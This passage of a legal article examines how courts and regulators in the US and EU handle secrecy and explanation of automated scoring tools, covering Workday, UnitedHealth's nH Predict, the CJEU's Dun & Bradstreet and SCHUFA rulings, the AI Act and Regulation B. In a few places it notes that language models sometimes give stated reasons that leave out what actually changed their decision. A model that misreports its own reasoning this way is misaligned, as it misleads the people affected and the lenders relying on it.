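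She also refused access to Workday's own tests for bias. Workday's lawyers had selected the data for the tests and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege protected them. The plaintiffs pointed out that Workday advertises its bias testing in an "AI Fact Sheet", but Beeler held that mentioning the tests did not waive the privilege. Privilege is harder to overcome than trade secrecy. The court in *Flores* could protect Northpointe's secrets by limiting who saw them, but courts generally don't override attorney-client privilege just because the other side needs the material. Maatman and colleagues, who advise employers, recommend for this reason that companies put lawyers in charge of bias testing. If many do, the best evidence about these tools may become very hard to obtain.

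The plaintiffs did win access to Workday's reports to the government about its workforce, because Workday uses the same tools to hire its own staff. These reports will help only a little, because the standard federal one, called EEO-1, counts employees by job, race and sex and doesn't show who was rejected or how old they were.

In June 2026 the court ruled that Workday must also face claims under California law, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). As of December 2026, no court appears to have ruled publicly on whether the tools discriminate.

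Beeler's reasoning would make things harder for the refused loan applicant from the opening section, who already could not get the weights from the lender. An expert would also need the lender's instructions, and a lawsuit against the provider might not produce them even if they were on the provider's servers. The applicant might have to sue one company and subpoena the other. Contracts could prevent this. CDF Labor Law advises employers to negotiate rights to scoring data and bias test results, and a deployer with a right to demand such material could no longer say that the material was beyond its control.

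### UnitedHealth: how the company used the tool, but not its rules

UnitedHealth owns naviHealth, which makes a tool called nH Predict, so it could not blame an outside vendor for missing evidence. Patients and the families of deceased patients sued both companies in 2023. They allege that the companies used nH Predict to refuse payment for care after hospital stays for patients on privately run Medicare plans. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions.

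Federal Medicare law ruled out several of the claims against UnitedHealth, but not those for breach of contract. UnitedHealth said in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. Cen and colleagues point out that the company's defence, that doctors decide and the tool only guides them, relies on the same division of responsibility that allowed the contract claims to survive.

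The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued on 9 March, gave the plaintiffs a great deal:

- documents about how nH Predict works, why the company developed it, and whether it was meant to replace doctors' judgment
- the names of the people who designed and approved it
- records from UnitedHealth's internal AI Review Board
- evaluations, pay and disciplinary records for staff who recommend care
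- the savings UnitedHealth expected on this kind of care when it bought naviHealth

Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins did not order production of the tool's data, rules or source code, or the medical guidelines behind it, because she was not persuaded that they were relevant to the contract claims. Trade secrecy played no part in her decision.

If the policy promised that a doctor would decide and a doctor merely signed what nH Predict produced, UnitedHealth broke the promise even if every prediction was right. Staff training, bonuses and emails are better evidence of whether that happened than source code is. The order also covers documents from 2017, two years before UnitedHealth says it began using the tool, so the plaintiffs can see what changed. Elkins cited a Senate investigation which found that denials of such care more than doubled after the company adopted the tool.

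But this evidence probably won't explain why nH Predict made its prediction for a particular patient. The plaintiffs will have documents describing how the tool works but not the rules it follows, and a description can leave out a step that matters, as happened with the DNA program FST. They could still win the case without learning why the tool made its prediction.

The companies later received more time to produce the documents. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota moved the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence on class certification to 14 September (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). In August, UnitedHealth Group asked to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over rates that a regulator has on file (*Defendants' Motion to Amend*, 2026). As of December 2026, no decision on the contract claims appears to be public.

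### Forbidding the use of an unexplained score

Smith's remedy in the Houston case avoids most of these disputes about access. A court asks whether the person affected has a fair way to check the score, and if not, it stops the agency from using the score. The court doesn't need to decide who controls the code, find an expert without ties to a competitor, or supervise an inspection. The remedy would work even for a neural network that its own developer can't explain, where disclosing the weights might achieve nothing. It would also give vendors a commercial reason to make their systems easier to check, since public agencies could not otherwise use them for such decisions.

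A ban can remove a score that is accurate on average, and the agency may replace it with a head teacher's opinion or an official's impression, which may be no easier to check. The people already affected also don't find out whether their scores were right. Idaho's disclosures were more useful here because they exposed specific faults that the department could then fix.

A more basic objection is that the remedy applies only to public bodies. Constitutional due process binds only governments, so a private employer, insurer or lender can still use a score that nobody can check. A person challenging a public body must also stand to lose something the Constitution protects, such as a job under contract or benefits already granted, and the score must matter enough to the outcome. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin court accepted a secret score as one factor among several. Houston's school district made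 a similar argument, but Smith did not believe that a hearing officer would freely ignore scores that the district used to decide which teachers were ineffective.

People challenging private companies have to find another legal basis. A court could hold UnitedHealth to its promise that doctors would decide, or stop Workday from offering a tool that unlawfully screens out older applicants, without requiring disclosure of the model. But each claim depends on a wrong other than secrecy. A private lender that has made no such promise, and whose model treats all groups alike, could refuse an applicant for reasons nobody can check, unless a statute requires it to explain the decision.

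## Dun and Bradstreet Austria: trade secrets under European data protection law

The European Union has such a statute, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and it binds private companies as well as public bodies. Under the GDPR, anyone subject to a fully automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on what a company must do if it considers that logic a trade secret. The CJEU interprets EU law for national courts, which then decide the disputes.

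### A contract for ten euros a month

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (CJEU, 2025) began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had assessed her automatically and found that she could not be relied on to pay.

The Austrian data protection authority ordered D&B to explain the assessment. D&B went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything beyond what it had already told her. It had sent her only a score and a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that D&B had broken the GDPR. D&B still provided nothing more, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough.

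CK challenged the city's decision before the Administrative Court in Vienna. The court noticed that the score D&B had sent her showed very good credit, but the profile behind the operator's refusal rated her unable to afford €10 a month. Even a perfect explanation of that score would therefore not have explained why the operator turned her down.

The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what information D&B had to give CK. The expert's list included CK's data, the formula, the value D&B had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To check that D&B was telling the truth, CK would also need other people's results under the same rule. The expert wanted at least 25 comparable cases with the names left in, according to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Richard de la Tour, 2024), a non-binding opinion by a CJEU Advocate General. The Vienna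 court asked the CJEU whether CK was entitled to all this, and what should happen if the material contained trade secrets or other people's data.

### What counts as an explanation

The CJEU held that CK had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. D&B had to describe concisely and intelligibly the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. It also had to explain why the two scores differed.

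Giving CK a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. The GDPR lets people contest certain automated decisions and express their point of view, and the CJEU reasoned that they can't do so effectively without understanding the decision. The complexity of the calculation did not excuse D&B from explaining it.

This reasoning rejects the expert's main demand, which was that CK see the formula because she could not understand her profile without it. De la Tour replied that an accessible account would mean more to her. He is right about most applicants, but someone with the formula could check whether the accessible account was true. De la Tour wanted the explanation to be complete enough for CK to verify it, but the CJEU's ruling does not repeat that requirement.

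The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. For the refused loan applicant and the toy model in the opening section, such an explanation could look like this:

| Application | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| As submitted | −2 | Refuse |
| No late payment | −1 | Refuse |
| Income of $70,000 instead of $50,000 | 2 | Approve |
| Debt of $10,000 instead of $30,000 | 2 | Approve |
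| Unflagged postcode | 3 | Approve |

The table shows the applicant that the postcode changed the decision and the late payment did not. But it also reveals the whole formula to anyone who knows that the score is a weighted sum. A late payment lowers the score by 1 point, a flagged postcode lowers it by 5, and each $10,000 of income or debt changes it by 2. The lender could protect the formula by disclosing only the decisions, without the scores. If the model were a large neural network, even the full table would reveal almost nothing about its weights, so its provider would have a weaker objection to this kind of explanation than a traditional credit agency does.

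Two months after the CJEU's ruling, a regional court in Bavaria turned the suggestion into an order. LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025) concerns a woman who had asked several banks for small consumer loans, typically €2,500 to €3,000, all of which refused her. The credit agency had to tell her which data it had used for each score it sent to the banks, and what that score would have been without each item. The court thought a formula would be useless to her but might be valuable to third parties interested in the agency's secrets.

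The order also deals with a problem that arises in activation patching, where disabling one of two redundant components changes nothing. Suppose an agency deducts 10 points from anyone with at least one unpaid debt, and a woman has two. Removing either debt leaves her score unchanged, so if the agency listed only the effects of single removals, unpaid debts would seem not to matter. The court told the agency to group similar items that have no effect when removed individually and give the score without the whole group.

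The court saw no sign that these answers would let anyone rebuild the agency's system. One person's answers probably wouldn't, but many people who pooled theirs might recover the weights of a simple scorecard. The court's stronger argument was that the agency's market position depended less on its software than on the many companies that regularly send it data. The court awarded the woman €3,000 for her feeling of powerlessness, though it accepted that she might well have received the same refusals even if the agency had followed the law.

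### Who sees the secret

A provision of Austria's data protection act had favoured D&B by excluding access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a provision, because a national law may not decide in advance a question that courts have to weigh case by case.

A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must instead give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much the applicant may see. The applicant may receive only part of the information, but according to the GDPR's preamble, secrecy should not be grounds for withholding all of it.

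In *Chubbs*, the California murder case, the defendant had to show that he needed the source code before the court would even consider how to protect it. The CJEU's procedure favours the applicant more, since the company has to show the secret to an official before it can withhold it. In *Flores*, the prisoners' expert was allowed to see the secret, but the CJEU's procedure doesn't guarantee that anyone on the applicant's side will. The Vienna court worried that CK could hardly challenge details that only a judge had read. In lawsuits over stolen trade secrets, EU law requires that at least one person from each side, as well as the lawyers, have access to the confidential evidence, but the CJEU did not extend that rule to people like CK.

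### When the scoring company becomes the decision-maker

The phone operator had refused CK's contract, but she sought the explanation from D&B. An earlier CJEU ruling sets out when a scoring company must give an explanation. In that case, SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. On that view, the duty to explain would fall on a customer such as CK's phone operator, which had bought the assessment from D&B.

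The CJEU (2023) rejected this argument in the case of OQ, a woman whom a lender had refused a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. The agency told her her score and outlined its methods, but cited trade secrecy when it refused to reveal which information it used and how it weighted it. The CJEU held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the agency's customer, such as a lender, "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

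The CJEU wanted to close a gap, so its solution puts the duty to explain on the company that holds the model. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would owe no explanation, and the lender could not give one because it generally doesn't have the information. Houston's teachers had faced much the same problem when the school district said that only SAS had the algorithms.

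The ruling also makes such scoring unlawful unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. In September 2025, the Austrian data protection authority applied the ruling to the agency KSV1870, after an energy supplier automatically rejected a customer with a poor score. The authority barred KSV1870 from scoring him for automated decisions without his consent, as datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports. The companies must also explain their decisions to him, according to noyb, the privacy group that filed the complaint.

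The duty does not move to the agency if no one can identify a decision that depended on the score. In June 2026, Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), overturned a ruling in favour of a man whose score a mail-order company had looked up in 2019. The lower court had found that a bad score could lead the company to refuse payment by instalments automatically, but it had not found that the company refused him anything. The agency's lawyers asked whether it was enough that their client might "somehow, somewhere, sometime" have encouraged an automated decision, and the Verwaltungsgerichtshof said it was not.

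German courts have taken a similar view. In *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring ohne Darlegung einer maßgeblich auf dem Score* (2025), the appeal court OLG München found that a claimant could not stop automated scoring without showing a decision that rested mainly on the score. A lower court, LG München II (2025), refused a request for the scoring logic because there was no automated decision, and added that the agency could rely on trade secrecy for its algorithm. This second point fits the CJEU's ruling if it means only that the applicant need not receive the algorithm, but conflicts with the ruling if it allows an agency to claim secrecy without letting the court examine what it is withholding.

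The Bayreuth court made the link much easier to prove. The woman had to say which banks had refused her, but the court then presumed that the scores had been decisive, since the banks were paying for them. The agency's contracts forbade customers to process the scores automatically, but the agency offered no evidence of how they actually decided. The presumption seems the fairer approach, because applicants rarely know how a bank used their score and would otherwise need evidence about the decision to have it explained. The boundary may yet change. Kellner and Legath (2025) noted in *Vorabentscheidungsersuchen zum automatischen Scoring (Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung)* that a court has referred another question about automated credit scoring to the CJEU.

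A lender can also avoid these rules by having an employee decide each application, as long as the employee doesn't simply follow the score.

### If the score came from a neural network

*SCHUFA* might not help someone whose lender rents a language model. The right to an explanation applies against "controllers", the GDPR's term for organisations that determine why and how to use personal data, and SCHUFA was one. A provider that runs loan applications through its model on the lender's instructions is more likely to be a "processor", which handles data on a controller's behalf. The duty to explain would then stay with the lender, as it does under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, which creates a separate right to an explanation. An applicant could argue that this reopens the gap the CJEU meant to close, but the court does not appear to have ruled on the point.

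The lender may be able to give an adequate explanation without seeing the model's weights. A bank that buys a finished score usually can't ask the agency to score an imaginary customer, but a lender with black-box access to a language model can resubmit the application with a different postcode. It could produce the table above this way, as long as the provider hasn't retired the model and the lender repeats each test to allow for random variation. The lender could not safely rely on the model's own stated reasons, because the CJEU requires an explanation of the principles "actually applied", and language models sometimes give reasons that leave out what changed their decision.

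It isn't clear what the court would receive if the company claimed trade secrecy. The ruling covers the information owed to the applicant, which does not include a formula, so a provider could argue that a judge never needs to see the weights. De la Tour expected that the right to an explanation would not affect trade secrets in most cases, for much the same reason. But the CJEU said that a court should weigh the interests "in full knowledge of the facts", which might require it to see the material the explanation is based on. Data protection authorities have a separate power to demand all the information they need for their work.

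A judge who received the weights would need an expert to make use of them. The Vienna court thought that only an expert could work out what information D&B had to give CK, even for a score based on data such as her date of birth, address and sex. With only black-box access, an expert assessing a neural network could repeat the lender's tests and try changes the lender had left out, such as altering a reference to the applicant's religion. Tracing how the postcode affected the refusal would require a working copy of the model and its activations for that application. The GDPR probably doesn't entitle the applicant to such an account, which most people would find no easier to follow than a formula.

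### Product liability: presuming a defect

A second European law can help an injured person win a case even if nobody explains the model. The Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products whether or not they were at fault. It covers AI and other software (Covington, 2025), and EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law.

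Suppose an app uses an AI model to recommend insulin doses, and a patient collapses after following its advice. If the patient sues the manufacturer and presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence while protecting its trade secrets. If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, the court presumes the app was defective. American courts can draw a comparable adverse inference when a party destroys or withholds evidence.

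Even if the manufacturer discloses everything, the patient's experts may be unable to make sense of it. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) describes a further presumption for claimants who face "excessive difficulties" because of technical or scientific complexity. The court can presume that the product was defective, that the defect caused the injury, or both, but the patient must still show that whatever is presumed is likely. The Directive therefore addresses both secrecy and complexity, the two reasons a model may be opaque. Manufacturers can rebut the presumptions, which gives them a reason to investigate their own models.

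Courts can also require the manufacturer to present evidence in an accessible and understandable form. According to Reed Smith, this may mean compiling or classifying material instead of handing over documents as they are. A file of model weights would probably not satisfy such an order.

The split between user and maker could still hinder disclosure, because the company selling the insulin app may rent its model and have no weights to disclose. Reed Smith advises companies to secure contractual access to the information they may need to defend a claim. The patient could also sue the maker of a defective component, who might be the model's provider.

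CK could not have used the Directive, because it covers harm to people but not financial loss (ActuIA, *Agents IA*, 2026), so a refused loan or phone contract falls outside it. It does cover medically recognised psychological injury and some damage to property and data. Members of the European Parliament disagree about whether to bring back separate liability rules for AI (Stanciuc, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, 2026).

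The Directive applies only to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and many countries will probably miss the deadline. When Reed Smith reviewed progress with less than four months to go, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, and twelve other countries had prepared drafts. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. The Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make the presumption easier to obtain there.

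Austria's consultation on its draft ended on 12 November. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that five days before the deadline, the government had still not put a bill before parliament. Until a country passes its law, people injured there generally can't enforce the Directive directly against a private company.

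## The EU AI Act and American rules: what deployers and providers must explain

The GDPR's right to an explanation covers only fully automated decisions, but Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act applies whenever a deployer takes a decision "on the basis of the output" of certain AI systems, even if an employee makes the final choice. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 86* entitles the person affected to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken".

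The Article 86 right to an explanation covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, education and assessing creditworthiness. It applies only to decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It also applies only where no other EU law provides the same right, so the GDPR still largely governs fully automated refusals.

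### Duties along the supply chain

A bank often depends on information from its suppliers to give this explanation. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that deployers can interpret its output, and to supply instructions that describe, where applicable, any features that help explain an output. Article 11 requires more detailed technical documentation, including the system's general logic and main design choices, but the provider writes it for the authorities, and the bank has no right to see it.

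Under Article 26, the bank must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the system, and tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make or support decisions about them. It must also keep any automatic system logs it controls for at least six months. These logs record events such as when the system ran, and the Act does not require anyone to save activations.

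Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, added AI models to the supplies this covers, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Act's preamble says suppliers need not compromise their trade secrets.

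Article 53 applies to providers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models that other companies build products on. These providers must give those companies documentation about what the model can and can't do, its architecture and number of parameters, and its training data, though they too may protect trade secrets. Each company in the chain therefore passes on a description of what it made, but none of these articles entitles the bank to the weights.

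### Which authorities can look inside

Article 74 gives national market surveillance authorities stronger powers, including full access to a high-risk system's documentation and training data. They can also demand its source code, but only if they need it to check that the system complies with the Act and tests based on the data and documents have proved insufficient. For a system a bank uses in lending, the authority is normally the national financial supervisor.

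Article 74 doesn't mention weights, but Annex VII, which covers inspections by outside certifiers, refers to access to "trained models" and their "relevant parameters". A provider could therefore argue that "source code" in Article 74 means something narrower. Providers of credit tools certify their own systems, so they never face an Annex VII inspection. If the tool uses a rented language model, its source code would show an inspector what the tool sends to the model, but not how the model responds.

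The supervisor can turn to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models, for information about the model itself. Article 75 lets the AI Office enforce access to that information when a supervisor can't finish an investigation without it. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model directly when documents don't establish whether the provider complies, or to investigate Europe-wide risks. It can appoint independent experts and request access through an interface or other technical means, "including source code". That wording seems broad enough to cover the experiments described in the opening section.

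The Omnibus also put the AI Office in charge of most systems built on the provider's own model. If a model developer sold its own credit tool to banks, the AI Office would supervise the developer and could ask for source code "by simple request or by decision". The developer could refuse a simple request but not a decision.

Article 78 of the AI Act allows officials to request only data that is strictly necessary, and requires them to keep trade secrets confidential and delete the data when they no longer need it. Under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, an official examines a trade secret to decide how much of it the applicant may learn. An inspector under the AI Act instead checks whether the system meets the Act's standards, and has no duty to tell a refused applicant what caused the refusal.

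### What applies in December 2026

The Omnibus postponed most of the high-risk duties. The amended timetable, in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 113*, produces this position for a credit tool on 6 December 2026:

| Article | Subject | Start date | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | Documentation of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Applies, but providers of models released earlier have until August 2027 |
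| 78 | Confidentiality | 2 August 2025 | Applies |
| 92 | Evaluation of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Applies |
| 74 | Authorities' access to high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | Applies, but the high-risk standards do not yet |
| 86 | Explanation of individual decisions | 2 August 2026 | Applies on paper, but probably covers no credit tool yet |
| 11, 13, 25, 26 | Duties of high-risk providers, suppliers and deployers | 2 December 2027 | Does not apply |

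For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the duties in the last row start on 2 August 2028.

The Omnibus postponed three sections of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX and still follows the Act's general start date. Even so, a bank that received an Article 86 request today would have two good reasons to refuse it.

First, Article 6, which makes the systems in Annex III high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. The bank could therefore argue that no credit tool is legally high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to Annex III directly and that nobody postponed the annex. The bank probably has the better argument, because the annex is a list and has no legal effect without the article that uses it.

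The second reason could protect the bank for much longer. Article 111, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the Chapter III date, unless their design later changes significantly. The exemption applies to everything in the Act except its bans and covers "operators", which include deployers. Every credit tool in use today would qualify. A tool launched in November 2027 could stay outside Article 86 for years, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

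The exemption may end sooner for tools built on rented models, because a vendor that switches to a new model may have significantly changed its tool's design. The Act doesn't settle whether such a switch counts as a significant change.

No court has ruled on what Article 86 requires. The Sofia District Court in Bulgaria has asked the CJEU about it in two disputes. In the first, a mobile operator, Yettel, sued a customer over unpaid bills that software had generated. One of the 17 questions in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) was whether a court may demand "the black box data, the source code and the algorithm". Inside Global Tech's *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision-Making* (2025) predicted a judgment by mid-2026, but none appears to be public. The CJEU rejected a second request in the same dispute in December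 2025 because it lacked sufficient information, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026).

The other dispute is between two insurers and concerns an expert's report produced with the help of software. The Bulgarian court asked whether the expert must fully explain the algorithm. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, which lists the case as pending, points out that requiring a full explanation would make proprietary software practically unusable in court, while not requiring one would mean that "explainability extends exactly as far as the licence agreement permits".

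Both disputes are poor tests of Article 86 because they began before it applied, and neither calculating phone bills nor helping a court expert is clearly an Annex III use. The AI standards writer Adam Leon Smith argued in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (May 2026) that neither case could succeed on Article 86 yet, and that both had problems besides timing.

### A bank, a vendor and a closed model

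Suppose that in 2028 a bank buys a new credit tool that the Act fully covers. The vendor built the tool on a closed language model, accessed through the developer's interface. The tool sends the model each application with several pages of the vendor's instructions, and the model returns a rating from 0 to 100 and a paragraph of reasons. The bank's policy is to refuse any application rated below 50. One applicant gets 41, and the paragraph gives her debts as the reason. A bank employee agrees and refuses the loan.

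| Company | What it holds | What it owes | What it can produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank (deployer) | The application, the rating, the cut-off and the employee's notes | An explanation to the applicant, notice that it uses the tool, and any logs it controls | An account of how it used the rating, and repeat tests if its contract allows them |
| Vendor (provider of the tool) | The instructions to the model, the tool's code and its test results | Instructions for the bank, and documents, data and sometimes source code for the supervisor | Tests on altered applications, and reasons for its own design choices |
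| Developer (provider of the model) | The weights, and any activations it has saved | Documentation and agreed technical access for the vendor, and model access for the AI Office | A mechanistic explanation, if it has the exact input and still keeps that version of the model |

The bank can truthfully tell the applicant that the tool rated her 41, that the bank normally refuses anyone rated below 50, and that an employee saw no reason to make an exception. It can also repeat the paragraph's statements about her debts, but it can't determine whether those debts lowered the rating.

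The vendor could check by sending her application to the model 100 times as she wrote it and 100 times with a different postcode. If the average ratings were 41 and 58 respectively, the postcode alone would explain why she fell below the cut-off, and the paragraph would have left out a decisive factor. These numbers are invented, but Arcuschin and colleagues found real omissions of this kind.

Only the developer could trace how the postcode lowered the rating, and to do so it would need the vendor's instructions as well as the application. But the developer has no obligation to the applicant and may never learn that she complained.

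Article 25 requires the vendor and the developer to agree on technical access, but the agreement only has to cover what the vendor needs to meet its own duties, and the Article 86 duty belongs to the bank. The vendor could argue that it needs access to activations to meet its own duty to make the output interpretable. This argument seems weak today, because Article 25 measures the necessary access by the "generally acknowledged state of the art", and few credit tools come with mechanistic explanations. It would become stronger if such explanations became normal practice.

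The bank's best protection is its contract with the vendor. The bank could insist on the right to submit test applications, help with individual complaints, and notice before the model changes. It could also require the vendor to keep the exact text it sends to the model for as long as an applicant can sue.

### The same bank with an open-weight model

Suppose the bank downloads a model with public weights, writes its own instructions and runs the resulting tool on its own computers. The bank is then both the provider and the deployer, because it built the tool and put it to use.

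| Company | What it holds | What it owes | What it can produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank (provider and deployer) | The weights, instructions, application, rating and cut-off | Everything the bank and the vendor owed before | Tests on altered applications, and a mechanistic explanation if current methods can find one |
| Developer of the open model | Training data and records | A copyright policy and a public summary of the training data | Possibly some account of why the model learned to respond to postcodes |

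The developer must provide fuller documentation if its model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk under the Act. Article 25's exemption for free, open-source components doesn't cover general-purpose models, so the bank and the developer are apparently supposed to have a written agreement. It's hard to see how that would work when anyone can download the weights without contacting the developer.

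If the bank keeps the weights and the exact input, it can run the model again when someone complains and recover almost the same activations, so it doesn't need to store them for every applicant. For a model with 80 layers, each producing 8,192 values for every word fragment, an application of 2,000 fragments would generate about 1.3 billion values, or 2.6 gigabytes at two bytes each.

Public weights also narrow the dispute over secrecy. The applicant's expert can download the same model, so the only secrets left are the bank's instructions and its cut-off, which might fill a few pages. A court could order the bank to disclose these under much simpler restrictions than a closed model would need. But if the bank has trained the model further on its own lending records, it can claim the new weights as a trade secret.

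The model would be no easier to understand, though, and the bank would need staff who can do activation patching.

### Does Article 86 require a mechanistic explanation?

Article 86 requires the deployer to explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Its wording almost certainly doesn't require a mechanistic explanation, since it doesn't mention the computations that produced the output. Deployers often have no access to the weights, and nothing else in the Act gives them that access. If Article 86 required a mechanistic explanation, most banks that rent a model would break the law every time someone asked for one. The CJEU's approach to the GDPR supports this reading, since it held that a formula would not be an adequate explanation for an ordinary applicant.

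On this narrow reading, the bank in the three-company example meets its duty by describing the rating, the cut-off, the employee's review and the stated concern about debt. The applicant learns that a machine influenced the decision and how much weight the bank gave its output. This is useful, particularly if she suspects the employee simply followed the rating.

But she cannot tell that her postcode made the difference. The European consumer organisation BEUC maintains in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the information must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. An explanation that wrongly named her debts as the cause would make her case worse, because she would spend her time disputing them. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) describes even more sceptical research from this year, including a Polish legal scholar's argument that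 technical explanations are a "regulatory fiction".

The narrow reading is right about mechanisms but requires too little of the bank. Even a clearly written explanation fails if it misstates the main elements of the decision, so the bank should have to check the model's stated reasons before repeating them. Black-box tests on altered applications would have revealed the postcode's influence. Such tests can still miss a cause that nobody thinks to vary, and the applicant has to trust that the bank ran them honestly. Giving a supervisor or an independent expert access to the model would address that problem better than sending the applicant a diagram of its internals.

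SmarterArticles also reports that three German researchers found it mathematically impossible for the most popular explanation methods to show whether a decision was wrong. A mechanistic explanation can't show this either, because it can't establish whether the applicant would have repaid the loan or whether the bank was entitled to consider where she lives.

If the rules required more from a bank that holds the weights, because it can find out more, a bank could reduce its duty by renting a closed model. That would reward companies for choosing systems they can't examine. A minimum standard of accuracy for every deployer would avoid this.

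### Credit refusals in the United States

American lenders have had to explain credit refusals for decades. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the federal rule that implements it, a lender that refuses an application must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The duty applies whether a person or a machine made the decision.

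The official commentary on Regulation B requires the lender's reasons to describe accurately the factors it actually considered. The lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short. The commentary also suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

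For scoring systems, the commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. The two methods can produce different reasons. The table applies both to the toy model from the opening section, 2I − 2D − L − 5P, using invented averages.

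| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Difference | Average of all applicants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 10 | 11 | −1 | 14 | −4 |
| Debt | −6 | −9 | +3 | −6 | 0 |
| Late payments | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Postcode | −5 | −1 | −4 | −1.5 | −3.5 |
| Total | −2 | 0.5 | −2.5 | 6 | −8 |

The main reason is the postcode under the first method and income under the second. The lender would have to disclose the postcode in either case, because the commentary forbids leaving out a principal reason.

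Anyone with the formula can do this calculation in a minute. A language model doesn't assign separate points to each factor, so the lender has to estimate each factor's effect, for example by changing one factor at a time. The estimates can depend on which other factors the lender holds fixed. If the lender instead copies the paragraph of reasons the model wrote into the letter, it risks omitting a principal reason and breaking the law.

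The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, said in a 2022 circular on complex models that a lender's failure to understand its own method is no defence, and that lenders may not use a model that prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. The Bureau has since withdrawn much of its guidance from those years, but the duty comes from the statute and Regulation B, neither of which exempts complex models.

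The duty has no trade-secret exception, and lenders hardly need one, because a list of four factors reveals little about a model's weights. The AI Act is designed to pass information along the supply chain to the bank, whereas the Equal Credit Opportunity Act makes the bank responsible for the reasons, whoever built the model. The bank must then get what it needs from the vendor or buy a different tool. This resembles Judge Smith's remedy in the Houston case, except that it also binds private lenders. The weakness of the American approach is that applicants see only the list and have no right under Regulation B to check how the lender chose it.

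### Colorado and California

Two states have adopted broader rules, but neither set of duties to explain decisions is due to apply in full until January 2027.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required deployers to state the principal reasons for an unfavourable decision, including how far an AI system contributed to it and what kinds of data the system used. The legislature postponed the law to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one, Senate Bill 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and loans. After an unfavourable outcome, the deployer has 30 days to describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language. People can also ask to correct wrong data and to have a human review the decision.

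The change brings Colorado closer to the narrow reading of Article 86, since describing a tool's role is much easier than giving the principal reasons for a result. Both versions protect trade secrets. Under the 2024 text, a deployer that withheld one had to tell the person and give the basis for withholding it, so people would at least have known that the explanation was incomplete.

California's regulations, issued under its consumer privacy law, took effect in January 2026, but businesses already using automated tools for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. A person can then ask how the tool processed their information to reach its output, and how the business used that output. The business may leave out trade secrets and, unlike a company under the GDPR, doesn't have to show them to an authority or a court first.

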